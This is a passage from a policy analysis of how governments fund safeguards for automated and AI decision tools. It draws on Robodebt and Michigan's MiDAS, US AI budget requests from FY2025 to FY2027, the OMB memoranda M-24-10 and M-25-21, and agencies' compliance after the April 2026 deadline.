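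Paying for staff checks might have done more. Between July and December 2016, about 80 percent of the initial letters led to a debt. Early in 2017 the department added a manual step before any averaging, among other changes, and in the next version of the scheme only about 52 percent of recipients ended up with a debt. The other changes may explain part of the fall. But averaging still figured in roughly 52 to 66 percent of debts over the next three financial years, and staff checks could not make those debts lawful because the rule that staff had to apply was itself unlawful.

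Michigan offers a better case for funding safeguards. The agency reversed 44 percent of the decisions in which an investigator took part. If it had needed to reverse only that share of the decisions the computer made alone, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false findings. That is a rough guess, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Investigators were also a weak safeguard, since 44 percent of the decisions they took part in were wrong.

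The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that were resolved through appeals and 62,784 that nobody appealed, so only about 7 percent of cases reached this safeguard. Yet the state auditor found that only 8 percent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. A single analyst tracking those results could have seen that something was badly wrong with MiDAS. US minimum practices now require this kind of monitoring for high-impact AI, and it costs very little compared with a refund programme.

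Political decisions also mattered in Michigan. The state had tightened eligibility two years before it launched MiDAS, and the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits later fell from 40 to 27 percent. "That was baked into the system," Steve Gray, who became head of the agency in 2019, told Bridge Michigan. Gray was a long-standing critic who had represented claimants and helped expose MiDAS.

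Funding for safeguards pays for information and a chance to correct mistakes, but someone must also be required to act. Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would create such requirements in the budget process. A department proposing a new measure should state whether the measure needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice on that question. For measures like Robodebt, the department should also document the assumptions behind the promised savings. These requirements cost almost nothing, and the government has since adopted reforms to the budget process. The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would need its own budget.

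### Famous failures and ordinary projects

Robodebt and MiDAS are well known because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often automation fails when governments don't pay for safeguards. A researcher would have to start with a full list of government systems and track all of them, including the uneventful ones. GAO's count of AI uses at US agencies could be a starting point, but it doesn't show how well the systems worked.

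The most useful comparison may be with the older Australian programme, which for years used the same kind of tax data for the same purpose but had an officer examine each file it selected. Staff seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. Holmes's main criticisms are of the changes Robodebt made. This is evidence, though from only one programme, that automation can work tolerably well when it selects the files to check and people interpret them.

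When a government tests a tool well, there is also usually no scandal. The Department of Veterans Affairs tested and retired a suicide-screening tool, and no inquiry had to investigate it. After the first Robodebt investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office still held, in its *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*, that well-managed automation could make decisions more accurate and consistent. This was a judgement about the technology's potential, and the office gave no success rate.

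A fair study would also have to count the harm from slow checks. Michigan's agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022, after the surge of claims during the pandemic, and it had made no payments on nearly 80 percent of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claims were presumably fraudulent, but the other claimants were waiting for money they were owed.

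## What did the 2025 US budget propose, and what became of it?

In March 2024, President Joe Biden asked Congress for money to carry out Executive Order 14110, which he had signed the previous October. The order directed agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers, hire AI specialists and put safeguards on their own AI. It also directed NIST to write guidance for testing AI models and required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Much of this work depended on the budget for fiscal 2025.

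Congress never passed the $300 million proposal that covered major AI risks. It funded agencies for 2025 by extending their 2024 budgets. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, before Congress had settled that year's funding.

### What Biden asked for

Four items in the request dealt directly with managing AI or its risks.

| Item | Amount | Stated purpose |
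|---|---|---|
| Mandatory AI proposal | $300 million | Address major risks from AI and advance its use for public good |
| Chief AI Officers and safeguards | $70 million | Make an official accountable for each agency's AI, adopt new AI and set minimum safeguards |
| AI hiring | $32 million or $40 million | Recruit and train AI staff across the government |
| Department of Commerce | $65 million | Safeguard, regulate and promote AI, partly through a new AI Safety Institute |

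The White House published two figures for the hiring money, $32 million in the main budget volume and $40 million in the volume of supporting analysis, according to FedScoop's *From research to talent*. Both figures cover the US Digital Service, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management.

The White House named 13 departments and agencies that would get significant extra money from the $70 million. An even split would give each about $5.4 million, or less if other agencies took a share. The hypothetical benefits agency described earlier needed $500,000 a year for safeguards on one tool, so $5.4 million would cover about ten such tools for a year if none of it went to the Chief AI Officer's staff. The 13 do not include Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs or the Social Security Administration, which all make decisions about people's benefits or care,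 though they may have had money for safeguards elsewhere in their budgets.

An OMB spokesperson said the $65 million for Commerce was for the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration requests $3B for federal AI application development, procurement and integration*. But in the budget text that Kraprayoon and colleagues reproduce, the money covers all of the department's work under the executive order, including the institute. *Research and Development*, another chapter of the White House's request, lists $50 million for NIST to develop standards and tests for safe AI, which probably makes up most of the $65 million.

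The spokesperson also gave a much larger total, "over $3 billion across agencies" to develop, test, buy and integrate AI, but no breakdown. That total may come from the research chapter, where the White House lists seven AI research items that add up to $3.07 billion, more than half of it for the National Institutes of Health. If so, most of the $3 billion was for research, and relatively little would have bought tools for government offices.

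Only two of the seven items, together 2.8 percent of the $3.07 billion, are plainly about managing AI risks. One is NIST's $50 million. The other is $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, to assess whether people could misuse AI to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That work included a yearly technical assessment of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A further $310 million, for a military research programme on "trustworthy technology", could count as risk management or as ordinary product development.

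### Inside the $300 million

The $300 million appears as a single line in the U.S. Government's *Summary Tables*, under a heading for proposals that cut across agencies. The line doesn't list an agency or divide the money between reducing risks and promoting AI. The White House expected agencies to spend the money over five years: $63 million in 2025 (about a fifth of the total), $138 million in 2026, $63 million in 2027, $21 million in 2028 and $15 million in 2029.

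The research chapter gives a partial breakdown. The White House lists an "AI Mandatory Proposal" of $200 million in a table of research spending by agency, with $93 million for basic research, $97 million for applied research and $10 million for facilities and equipment. The money would help scientists in many fields use AI to speed up their work.

This $200 million was very probably part of the $300 million, because the summary tables contain only one mandatory proposal for AI, but the White House didn't say so. If it was, two-thirds of the money was for AI in science, which left at most $100 million for major AI risks and every other public use of AI combined. Some of the science money might have paid for work to make AI more reliable, but nothing in the chapter indicates this.

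Congress would have had to divide the remaining $100 million in the law or let OMB do so afterwards. If the law had not divided the money, an agency could have spent its whole share on promoting AI and still served one of the budget line's two stated purposes.

### Why ask for mandatory money?

The budget documents do not explain why the $300 million was mandatory, but the spending limits of the time may be the reason. A 2023 law capped the discretionary money that Congress could provide for 2024 and 2025. According to the White House's *Budget Process* (2024), the request for ordinary non-defence programmes was $710.7 billion, in line with the cap. A further $300 million in discretionary money for AI would have had to come from other programmes, whereas mandatory money fell outside the cap.

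The White House treated at least one other technology programme similarly, requesting $4 billion in mandatory funding and only $41 million in discretionary funding for regional technology hubs. This suggests that officials used mandatory proposals for plans that didn't fit under the cap, though it doesn't prove that this was their reason in the case of AI.

Mandatory funding would also have helped a testing team recruit, because specialists are less likely to leave a well-paid job for a post that Congress might not fund the following year. But the declining funding schedule looks better suited to grants and projects than to a permanent staff.

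However, the pay-as-you-go rule would require Congress to offset the new mandatory spending with savings or revenue. The budget proposed more than enough tax increases to cover the $300 million, but a divided Congress was unlikely to pass them. Nextgov/FCW's *Biden's $1.67 trillion budget boosts tech, AI* describes the whole request as facing "daunting odds of enactment".

The cap doesn't fully explain the choice of mandatory funding, since $300 million was only 0.04 percent of the non-defence request. If the White House had thought the AI money urgent, it could have made room for it with tiny cuts elsewhere. A mandatory proposal let it show concern about AI risks without taking money from any other programme.

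### How large was the request?

The White House requested $75.1 billion for information technology at civilian agencies in 2025. The $300 million and the $70 million add up to $370 million, so:

$370 million ÷ $75.1 billion = 0.49 percent

That is about $1 for every $200 of technology spending. This compares only the size of the two amounts, because some of the AI money would have gone to research grants outside agencies' technology budgets.

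Only part of the $370 million was for managing risk. Excluding the $200 million that was probably for AI in science leaves $170 million, or 0.23 percent. The amount for managing risk would be lower still, because some of the remaining money was for promoting AI. Even the $70 million line was partly for adopting "new AI technologies to improve government services", according to the budget wording quoted by Nextgov/FCW.

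Adding the $65 million for Commerce and the $37 million for testing whether AI could help people make weapons brings the total to $272 million, or 0.36 percent. That total still includes the full amount of every mixed budget line, even though only part of each was for risk management.

These percentages don't show that the request was too small. A technology budget pays for laptops and payroll systems that need no AI safeguards. Spending on AI adoption would be a better comparison, but the White House published no total for it. The spokesperson's $3 billion isn't a usable substitute, because it appears to be mostly research money and to include some of the risk management money.

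### What Congress did

Biden sent Congress his 2025 budget request a week after it had passed six 2024 spending bills that cut funding for NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. Both agencies had important duties under the executive order. Ambrose (2024) reports in *Most Non-Defense Science Agencies Would See Increases Under FY25 Budget* that these cuts offset part of the increases Biden was seeking. Congress had allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute.

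Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024 under stopgap funding, and Congress never passed the 12 regular spending bills. On March 15, 2025, Trump signed a continuing resolution that covered all 12 until the end of September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025).

A continuing resolution normally repeats the previous year's amounts, so an agency gets an increase only if Congress writes an exception. The $70 million consisted of increases for 2025, so there was no matching 2024 amount to repeat. Agencies could still pay for Chief AI Officers and safeguards out of their general budgets.

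The officers didn't necessarily cost much. FedScoop reported in 2024 that many agencies had given the title to an official who already ran data, technology or information. Testing tools and hearing appeals take many more hours of work, which an agency can't get by giving someone a second title.

The $300 million needed its own law, and Congress never passed one. Later in 2025, however, Congress did provide mandatory funding for AI in that year's budget law. GAO counted $1.7 billion, more than five times what Biden had proposed. Republicans, who by then controlled the White House and both chambers, passed the law without Democratic votes. Mandatory funding for AI was therefore possible, but Biden's proposal had lacked a majority.

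### The end of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, so companies no longer had to report their safety tests under it. Three days later, he signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

Revoking the order did not cancel any funding, because the order provided none. If Congress had passed the $300 million in 2024, the revocation would not have repealed that law either. But Trump's officials would have decided how to spend whatever was left, and with wording as loose as Biden's, they could have spent nearly all of it on promoting AI.

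Some of the intended recipients were also repurposed or closed. On the day of the revocation, Trump turned the US Digital Service, one of the three bodies due to receive the hiring money, into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting effort. The US Agency for International Development, one of the 13 agencies due to share the $70 million, closed in 2025.

Although the order was revoked, Vought's April 2025 memorandum kept Chief AI Officers and required minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies therefore still had much of the work that Biden had wanted to fund, but without the extra $70 million.

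### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

Trump's first budget request, for fiscal 2026, proposed to cut NSF's budget by more than half while keeping its AI research funding at about the same level. It included no similar commitment to research into AI risks. Congress rejected most of the cut.

For fiscal 2027, the clearest evidence is in GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a market analysis for government contractors. It lists these amounts:

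| Agency | Request | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | $202 million | Using AI in rulemaking, permits and public comments, among other needs |
| FBI | $166 million | AI tools for responding to terrorism |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | $45 million | Detecting biological threats, partly with AI |
| Department of Labor | $8 million | Expanding AI, including meeting risk standards for high-impact uses |
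| Department of Veterans Affairs | $4.7 million | Testing and expanding AI tools while maintaining rules for safe use |
| Office of Personnel Management | $2.5 million | Updating federal job classifications with AI |
| Food and Drug Administration | $2 million | Adding AI to two central processing systems |

Only two of the descriptions, those for Labor and Veterans Affairs, mention managing the risks of AI itself. These two requests total $12.7 million, or 3 percent of the $430.2 million listed, and each request would also fund adoption. GovWin selected the items for companies looking for government contracts, so the list probably leaves out work that agencies do with their own staff. That makes it a poor basis for estimating the whole government's spending on safeguards.

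The administration's research priorities still cover AI risks. GovWin also quotes OMB's list for 2027, which includes protecting AI systems from attack and making them easier to understand and control. Better methods of control might help people stop a system that was behaving dangerously. But the list gives no dollar amounts, so an agency could satisfy it with a large programme or a small one.

### The Genesis Mission

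The clearest change since Biden's request is the growth of the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It began at the Department of Energy, which built a shared platform of data, computing power and AI tools for researchers. The mission had no defined budget at launch, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

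In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, along with 278 projects that the Department of Energy had selected. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out 18 scientific challenges, ranging from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components, but none of them is to make AI itself safer.

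The nearest is a plan to use AI to detect biological threats early and trace their source. It could limit the damage if someone made a pathogen with AI's help, but it wouldn't show whether a particular model could give that help. Another challenge is to build automated laboratories that scientists can operate from anywhere in the country. Agencies would need to consider who could misuse these laboratories, but the announcement doesn't mention funding for this.

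NIST, which houses CAISI, joined the mission in August. It is taking part through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). CAISI's testing and the administration's voluntary agreements with AI companies continue separately, so the Genesis challenges do not cover all federal work on AI risks.

The $5 billion is more than 16 times Biden's $300 million, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The White House didn't give a period for the $5 billion, and the commitments include datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Much of the money seems to come from existing budgets. Kovac reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

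Members of Congress at that hearing asked whether the mission was taking money from other science. According to UIDP, a network of universities and companies, they cited a *Nature* article alleging that about $1.5 billion of NSF funding was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. Kratsios replied that the White House didn't choose individual NSF projects, and referred questions about the allocation to NSF. His reply didn't settle whether the White House had moved the money, because it could change NSF's overall priorities without choosing individual projects.

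Using AI to speed up science was already a priority under Biden, and at $200 million it was probably the largest part of the mandatory proposal. But Biden's proposal also included a promise to address major AI risks, which the Genesis announcement lacks. The two administrations therefore differ less in their support for AI in science than in whether they tied that support to work on AI's dangers.

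The administration's science priorities will also affect the fiscal 2028 budget. In July, Kratsios published a report on renewing American science, with new budget guidance for research agencies. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) tells those agencies to follow the guidance in their submissions to OMB. The President's budget request is due in February 2027.

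## Can agencies be required to pay for safeguards?

Congress never provided the extra $70 million for safeguards on agencies' own AI, but OMB required agencies to put the safeguards in place anyway. Shalanda Young, OMB director under President Biden, imposed the requirement in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. Vought replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which is now in force. Both directors left agencies to find the money.

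### The resource clauses

The memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) told agency heads to consider what resources compliance would take, "prioritizing current resources or requesting additional resources via the budget process". Each Chief AI Officer had to advise the agency's chief financial officer on the cost. A Chief AI Officer who lacked testers could therefore cite the memorandum when asking for them in the next year's budget. But agency heads had to prioritize or request resources only "as needed", and they decided what was needed.

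Vought wrote that agencies "must allocate appropriate resources and responsibilities" and left out the reference to requesting more. "Allocate" sounds firmer than "consider", but Vought didn't define "appropriate". He also told agencies to use existing tools and resources for AI governance "whenever possible to avoid the creation of additional bureaucracy". An agency can still ask for safeguard money in its budget request, but the request goes to the same office that told it to use existing resources where possible.

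Vought also put adoption first. He opened with orders to remove barriers to AI, and the White House's summary of the policy, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". So the official best placed to argue for testers must also promote the tools that testers might delay. Young had also given the officers both jobs, but with more duties on risk.

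Most of the safeguards survived, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes. Vought merged Young's separate categories for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights into one category, "high-impact" AI. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, expected agencies to find one category "significantly easier" to apply, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*.

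Vought also made it easier to exempt a tool. Under Young, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a tool on the list of sensitive uses didn't need the safeguards, and the officer had to tell OMB within 30 days. Vought let another suitable official decide, as long as the Chief AI Officer got written notice. Young also required agencies, where practicable, to let people choose a human instead of the AI, but Vought kept that choice only for people in pilot programmes, and only "when possible".

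### From the high-impact test to the off switch

If the invented benefits agency applied Vought's rules to its $2 million screening tool, it would first have to decide whether the tool is high-impact. Vought presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 kinds of use, including medical diagnosis, policing, federal hiring and benefit claims, if its output is a principal basis for the decision. The agency can rebut the presumption in writing, and its best argument would be that a caseworker, not the tool, refuses the doubtful claims. A tool can be high-impact even when a person oversees it, but the argument could succeed under Vought's wording because a tool can also contribute to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it.

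In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, used that discretion to tell agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Employment decisions are on Vought's list, but OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review is the basis for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT replied that an AI tool's summaries and recommendations could still heavily influence who gets the job, with none of the minimum practices in place.

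Anex-Ries has the better argument. Agencies buy such tools to reduce the time officials spend reading applications. Officials would probably save little time if they did the full review OPM describes, and they wouldn't meet OPM's condition if they skimmed the AI's summary instead.

If the benefits agency accepts that its tool is high-impact, it must apply seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | When it pays |
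|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the tool against realistic outcomes and plan how to reduce the risks | Before launch |
| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, data, likely effects, costs and savings | Before launch and at each update |
| Monitoring | Look for failing performance and harm to people's rights | While the tool runs |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret this particular tool's output | Periodically |
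| Human oversight | Keep people accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable | While the tool runs |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review, when appropriate | While the tool runs |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use their comments | From design onwards |

Most of these practices cost money for as long as the agency uses the tool. The invented agency had dropped monitoring, appeals and half the training to save $300,000, but Vought requires all three. The agency could save part of the $150,000 for appeals by extending a process it already has. The impact assessment also needs comments from a reviewer who didn't help develop the tool, but that reviewer works for the same agency.

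Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices. Young's deadline was December 1, 2024. If a high-impact tool doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". At the invented agency, caseworkers would then go back to reading every application themselves.

The agency could lawfully avoid some of the safeguards by calling the project a pilot. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", but Vought sets no maximum for either. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for a short trial, but it becomes a loophole if the agency keeps renewing the pilot.

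The Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice for this tool, after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Lack of money isn't a listed reason, but an agency that had already cut its caseworkers could argue, perhaps correctly, that moving the rest to appeals would impede critical operations.

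Young had also allowed agencies a single one-year extension if they showed OMB how they would eventually comply. Vought offers no extensions, but an agency that needs more time may seek a waiver, which doesn't require a plan to comply later.

Chief AI Officers have two duties that directly concern money: advising the agency head and the chief financial officer on the resources needed to comply, and supporting efforts to track AI spending. Neither duty gives them control of a budget. Vought asks agencies to summarize each tool's direct costs in its impact assessment but not to list the cost of safeguards separately, so the assessments can't be used to calculate what safeguards cost across the government.

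### Why OMB refused to tie budgets to safeguards

OMB published a draft of Young's memorandum on November 1, 2023, and received 208 written submissions over the next five weeks. It issued the final version on March 28, 2024, and responded to the submissions the same day in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

Some commenters suggested that OMB approve an agency's budget, and recommend funding for it, only if the agency complied with the memorandum and documented that it was using dedicated money "directly and solely toward AI risk management". OMB didn't name these commenters. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, may have been one of them, since its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) has a section on funding for risk management, training and compliance. EPIC also urged OMB to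 enforce its guidance.

OMB declined, saying that it had "multiple methods" for overseeing agencies and didn't consider it "necessary or appropriate to precommit" to these consequences, particularly when the laws and executive orders on agencies' use of AI didn't specify them.

The legal part of this answer is weak. The AI laws may not mention budget conditions, but a broader law on government technology covers them. The U.S. Code's *Title 40* lets OMB's director take "any action that the Director considers appropriate", including through the budget process, to hold an agency head accountable for managing information technology. The director can recommend a lower or higher budget for the agency and, according to PolicyRisk's summary in *Title 40, §11303*, restrict its technology money.

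OMB also read its powers more broadly elsewhere in the same document. When a commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using non-compliant AI, OMB defended the rule partly by citing a law that lets its director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to the appropriate use of AI. That law doesn't specify a stop-use rule either. OMB probably had the power to set budget conditions and chose not to promise to use it.

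There were better reasons not to threaten noncompliant agencies with budget cuts. An agency may fail to comply because it is short of money, and a cut would worsen the shortage. If the hypothetical agency lost part of its claims budget because it had no caseworkers for appeals, the cut would further harm the claimants who already lacked that help. The threat would also be hard to believe, since OMB is unlikely to hold up the whole Veterans Affairs budget over one untested tool, and Congress could restore the money.

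These objections apply to automatic cuts, but OMB could have chosen something milder, such as refusing to support new money for a high-impact tool until the agency had a funded plan for the safeguards. That would have left existing services alone, but OMB's document doesn't discuss it. OMB also gave up most of the deterrent by keeping all its choices open, because a chief financial officer has little reason to fund testers to avoid a penalty that OMB has never described.

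The demand for dedicated money had a separate problem. The invented agency couldn't count what it spent on data cleaning as money spent "solely" on risk, because clean data also serves adoption. It couldn't count a tester who also worked on cybersecurity either, so it might hire two people where one would do. OMB didn't raise this objection, but its reason for rejecting a different proposal, that agencies do AI work with their own staff whenever feasible, also applies here. OMB said a broad rule on resources would be "impractical and intrusive" when agencies use AI in such different ways.

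### The cybersecurity comparison

Less than four months later, OMB used the budget process to push agencies to manage another kind of risk. Young and Coker (2024), in *Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget*, told agencies which cybersecurity goals to fund. Harry Coker was the national cyber director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. OMB had issued similar guidance for the two previous budgets, according to GovWin's *OMB’s Cybersecurity Priorities for Agency FY 2026 Budgets* (2024).

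The guidance provided no extra money, so agencies had to meet these goals within the spending limits OMB had already given them. They had 120 days to submit a plan for "zero trust", a design in which a network keeps checking users even after they are inside it. For their most important systems, they had to report their current progress and the progress they expected by the end of fiscal 2026. Agencies that regulate industry had to budget for enough inspectors and auditors. All agencies had to keep refining their estimates of the cost of replacing encryption that quantum computers might break. OMB and Coker's office then reviewed the budget submissions together, looked for gaps and told agencies whether their plans were adequate.

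This is much milder than what the commenters wanted for AI, because Young and Coker didn't threaten to reject a budget that fell short. OMB could therefore have issued similar guidance on AI safeguards without reversing its refusal.

OMB also publishes what agencies spend on cybersecurity. In the 2025 request, the White House divided its roughly $13 billion for civilian cybersecurity among more than 70 agencies, down to $200,000 for the Federal Maritime Commission. It also broke down the larger agencies' planned spending by purpose, including $5.2 billion for detecting attacks and $296 million for recovering from them, slightly less than the year before. The paragraph on AI in the same document gives only lump sums.

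The gap remains in the 2027 budget. OMB's *Management* (2026), the chapter on running the government, comes with two tables of cybersecurity spending but none of AI spending, though it reports more than 3,500 uses of AI.

Outsiders use the cybersecurity figures. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) shows the Department of Justice's request rising by a third and that of Health and Human Services falling by 10 percent. It also gives OMB's latest figure for total cybersecurity spending in 2025, $12.3 billion, about $700 million below the original request. A member of Congress could ask either department to explain the change in its request.

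Publishing the tables doesn't prevent cuts, however. The administration proposed $12.2 billion for cybersecurity in 2027, slightly less than in 2026, and FedScoop links the drop to a $707 million cut to the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. GovWin couldn't tell whether the lower total reflected restraint, greater efficiency or a move to classified programmes. Publication is also partly a matter of custom. For 2026, OMB released the spending table without the priorities that usually accompany it, according to GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets are a Mixed Bag for FY 2026*.

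### What a version for AI would need

The hardest part would be agreeing on what to count. For cybersecurity, OMB sorts spending by functions that NIST has defined, such as "detect" and "recover". For AI, it could use the seven minimum practices, because agencies already have to document each of them for high-impact tools. Costs that serve both adoption and risk management could go in a separate column. The invented agency would then report $1.6 million for adoption, $500,000 for risk management and $400,000 for data that serves both, without having to guess how to split the last figure.

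OMB would need the adoption figure as well, or readers couldn't tell whether safeguards were keeping pace with adoption. Many agencies get some of their AI inside ordinary software, where it has no separate price. OMB could leave such products out, since Vought already uses a legal definition of an AI system that excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

Agencies might be required to have money for monitoring and appeals for every high-impact tool in the coming year, which OMB could check against each agency's list of AI uses. This would be a better target than spending alone, because an agency that abandoned its riskiest tool would be safer but spend less on safeguards.

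OMB would also need staff who can judge whether $100,000 is enough to monitor a benefits tool. The national cyber director's office can help it with cybersecurity. OMB chairs a council of Chief AI Officers that could help with AI, but most members work for the agencies whose requests OMB would be judging.

None of this would require a new law. Agencies have already sent OMB their fiscal 2028 budget requests, so new guidance would first affect the 2029 budget, for which agencies submit requests in late summer 2027.

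### Does a duty without money change anything?

There is a reasonable economic argument for leaving the duty unfunded. Suppose the hypothetical tool would save $2.3 million in staff time in its first year. It looks worth buying at $2 million without safeguards, but with them it costs $2.5 million, more than it would save that year. Software that summarises meeting notes needs no minimum practices, so it would still be worth buying if it cost $2 million and saved the same amount. The duty therefore steers the agency towards less risky uses. If Congress paid for the safeguards separately, the agency would see only the $2 million price and might buy a tool that costs taxpayers more than it saves.

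OPM's memo offers some evidence that the duty has this effect. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that failure to adopt AI might be harming the quality and efficiency of federal hiring. If they are right, the prospect of applying the safeguards had deterred some agencies, though both officials wanted more adoption. Their account also suggests that the duty could deter useful adoption. The $2.3 million in the example leaves out what faster payments are worth to claimants, so the agency might reject a tool that would have done more good than harm.

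The argument also assumes that agencies really pay for the safeguards. They may find it cheaper to produce documents. An agency can describe the caseworkers it already has as "human oversight" and write an impact assessment that nobody outside the agency checks. The invented agency saves $300,000 by skipping safeguards, and if someone makes it switch the tool off, it wastes the $2 million it spent on adoption. On money alone, skipping them is worthwhile unless the chance of that is at least:

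$300,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 15 percent

Vought leaves most of the enforcement to the agencies. OMB can ask for evidence in periodic reviews or on request, but he doesn't say how often it will. An agency that expects OMB to check one tool in twenty has a financial reason to risk skipping safeguards.

Even an honest agency might staff its appeals desk by closing the telephone helpline, which could leave claimants no better off.

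Requiring an agency to add safeguards without extra funding probably works best before it signs a contract, when the safeguards are part of the price and the agency can still say no. It works worst for tools already in use, especially if the staff who used to do the work have left. For those tools, there is a good case for funding safeguards separately for a year or two, so that the agency doesn't have to cut a service to pay for them.

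### Five levers, from weakest to strongest

The levers below are in order of how hard it is for an agency to avoid paying for safeguards.

| Lever | Example | If the agency ignores it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Chief AI Officers' guidance on resources | Nothing happens | The chief financial officer can say no |
| Reporting | Cybersecurity spending tables, published waivers | It may face awkward questions | Agencies can relabel spending |
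| Stop-use rule | Vought's rule for high-impact AI | It must switch the tool off | The agency decides whether the rule applies |
| Budget condition | The proposal OMB refused | OMB recommends less money | A cut can hurt an agency that is already short |
| Earmarked appropriation | A clause in a spending law that reserves money for testing | Spending the money on something else is unlawful | The money may buy poor tests |

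Whether the stop-use rule or the budget condition is stronger is debatable. On paper, switching a tool off is the harsher consequence, and if OMB inspected tools itself and shut down a few, agencies would fear the rule more than a budget condition that OMB seldom applied. But agencies currently judge their own compliance with the stop-use rule, whereas OMB would judge whether they had met a budget condition.

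Only Congress can earmark an appropriation, and an earmark guarantees spending on safeguards only if it sets a minimum. The 2024 money for the AI Safety Institute was "up to" $10 million, a ceiling that would have allowed the institute to receive nothing. But Congress would have to set a minimum long before an agency knew which tools it would be running, and an agency that dropped a risky tool could be left with testing money it didn't need. Congress could reduce that problem by reserving the money for a team of testers who serve the whole agency, instead of tying it to one tool.

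## What did US agencies do when the safeguards fell due?

By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document the minimum practices for every high-impact AI tool in use or switch the tool off. They switched off very few. Some agencies filled in the missing information, others decided their tools weren't high-impact after all, and the Department of Homeland Security published no update until July.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the best account of the first weeks after the deadline. Its reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and also read the annual inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish. They couldn't inspect the tools, and they describe results for only 15 agencies, so the survey doesn't give a government-wide compliance rate. It is more useful for comparing officials' statements with their own inventories.

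| Agency | What officials told FedScoop | What the inventory listed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | All practices were in place | One high-impact use, which removes personal information from records |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring plans and independent review both unfinished |
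| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no appeals information for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Checks were under way | One records tool relabelled as not high-impact; one deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements |
| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to stop any tool | No risk levels for any use |

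Veterans Affairs offers the best evidence that the deadline changed something. Its 90 uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it withdrew about 4 percent of the high-impact tools it had been running. But officials can complete a form without testing a tool well. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, the security technologist Schneier complains that inventory descriptions are typically one sentence long. A patient reading such an entry might learn that the department had tested a colonoscopy tool, but not how many growths the tool missed.

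The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation did not respond to FedScoop or post an update. Before the deadline, some parts of the Justice Department had said their assessments were still in progress, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos laboratory, where the Chief AI Officer had waived independent review of a document search tool. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. An official who can relabel a tool as not high-impact with a sentence or two of explanation has little reason to go through the longer waiver process.

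### How many tools does the rule cover?

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community are exempt.

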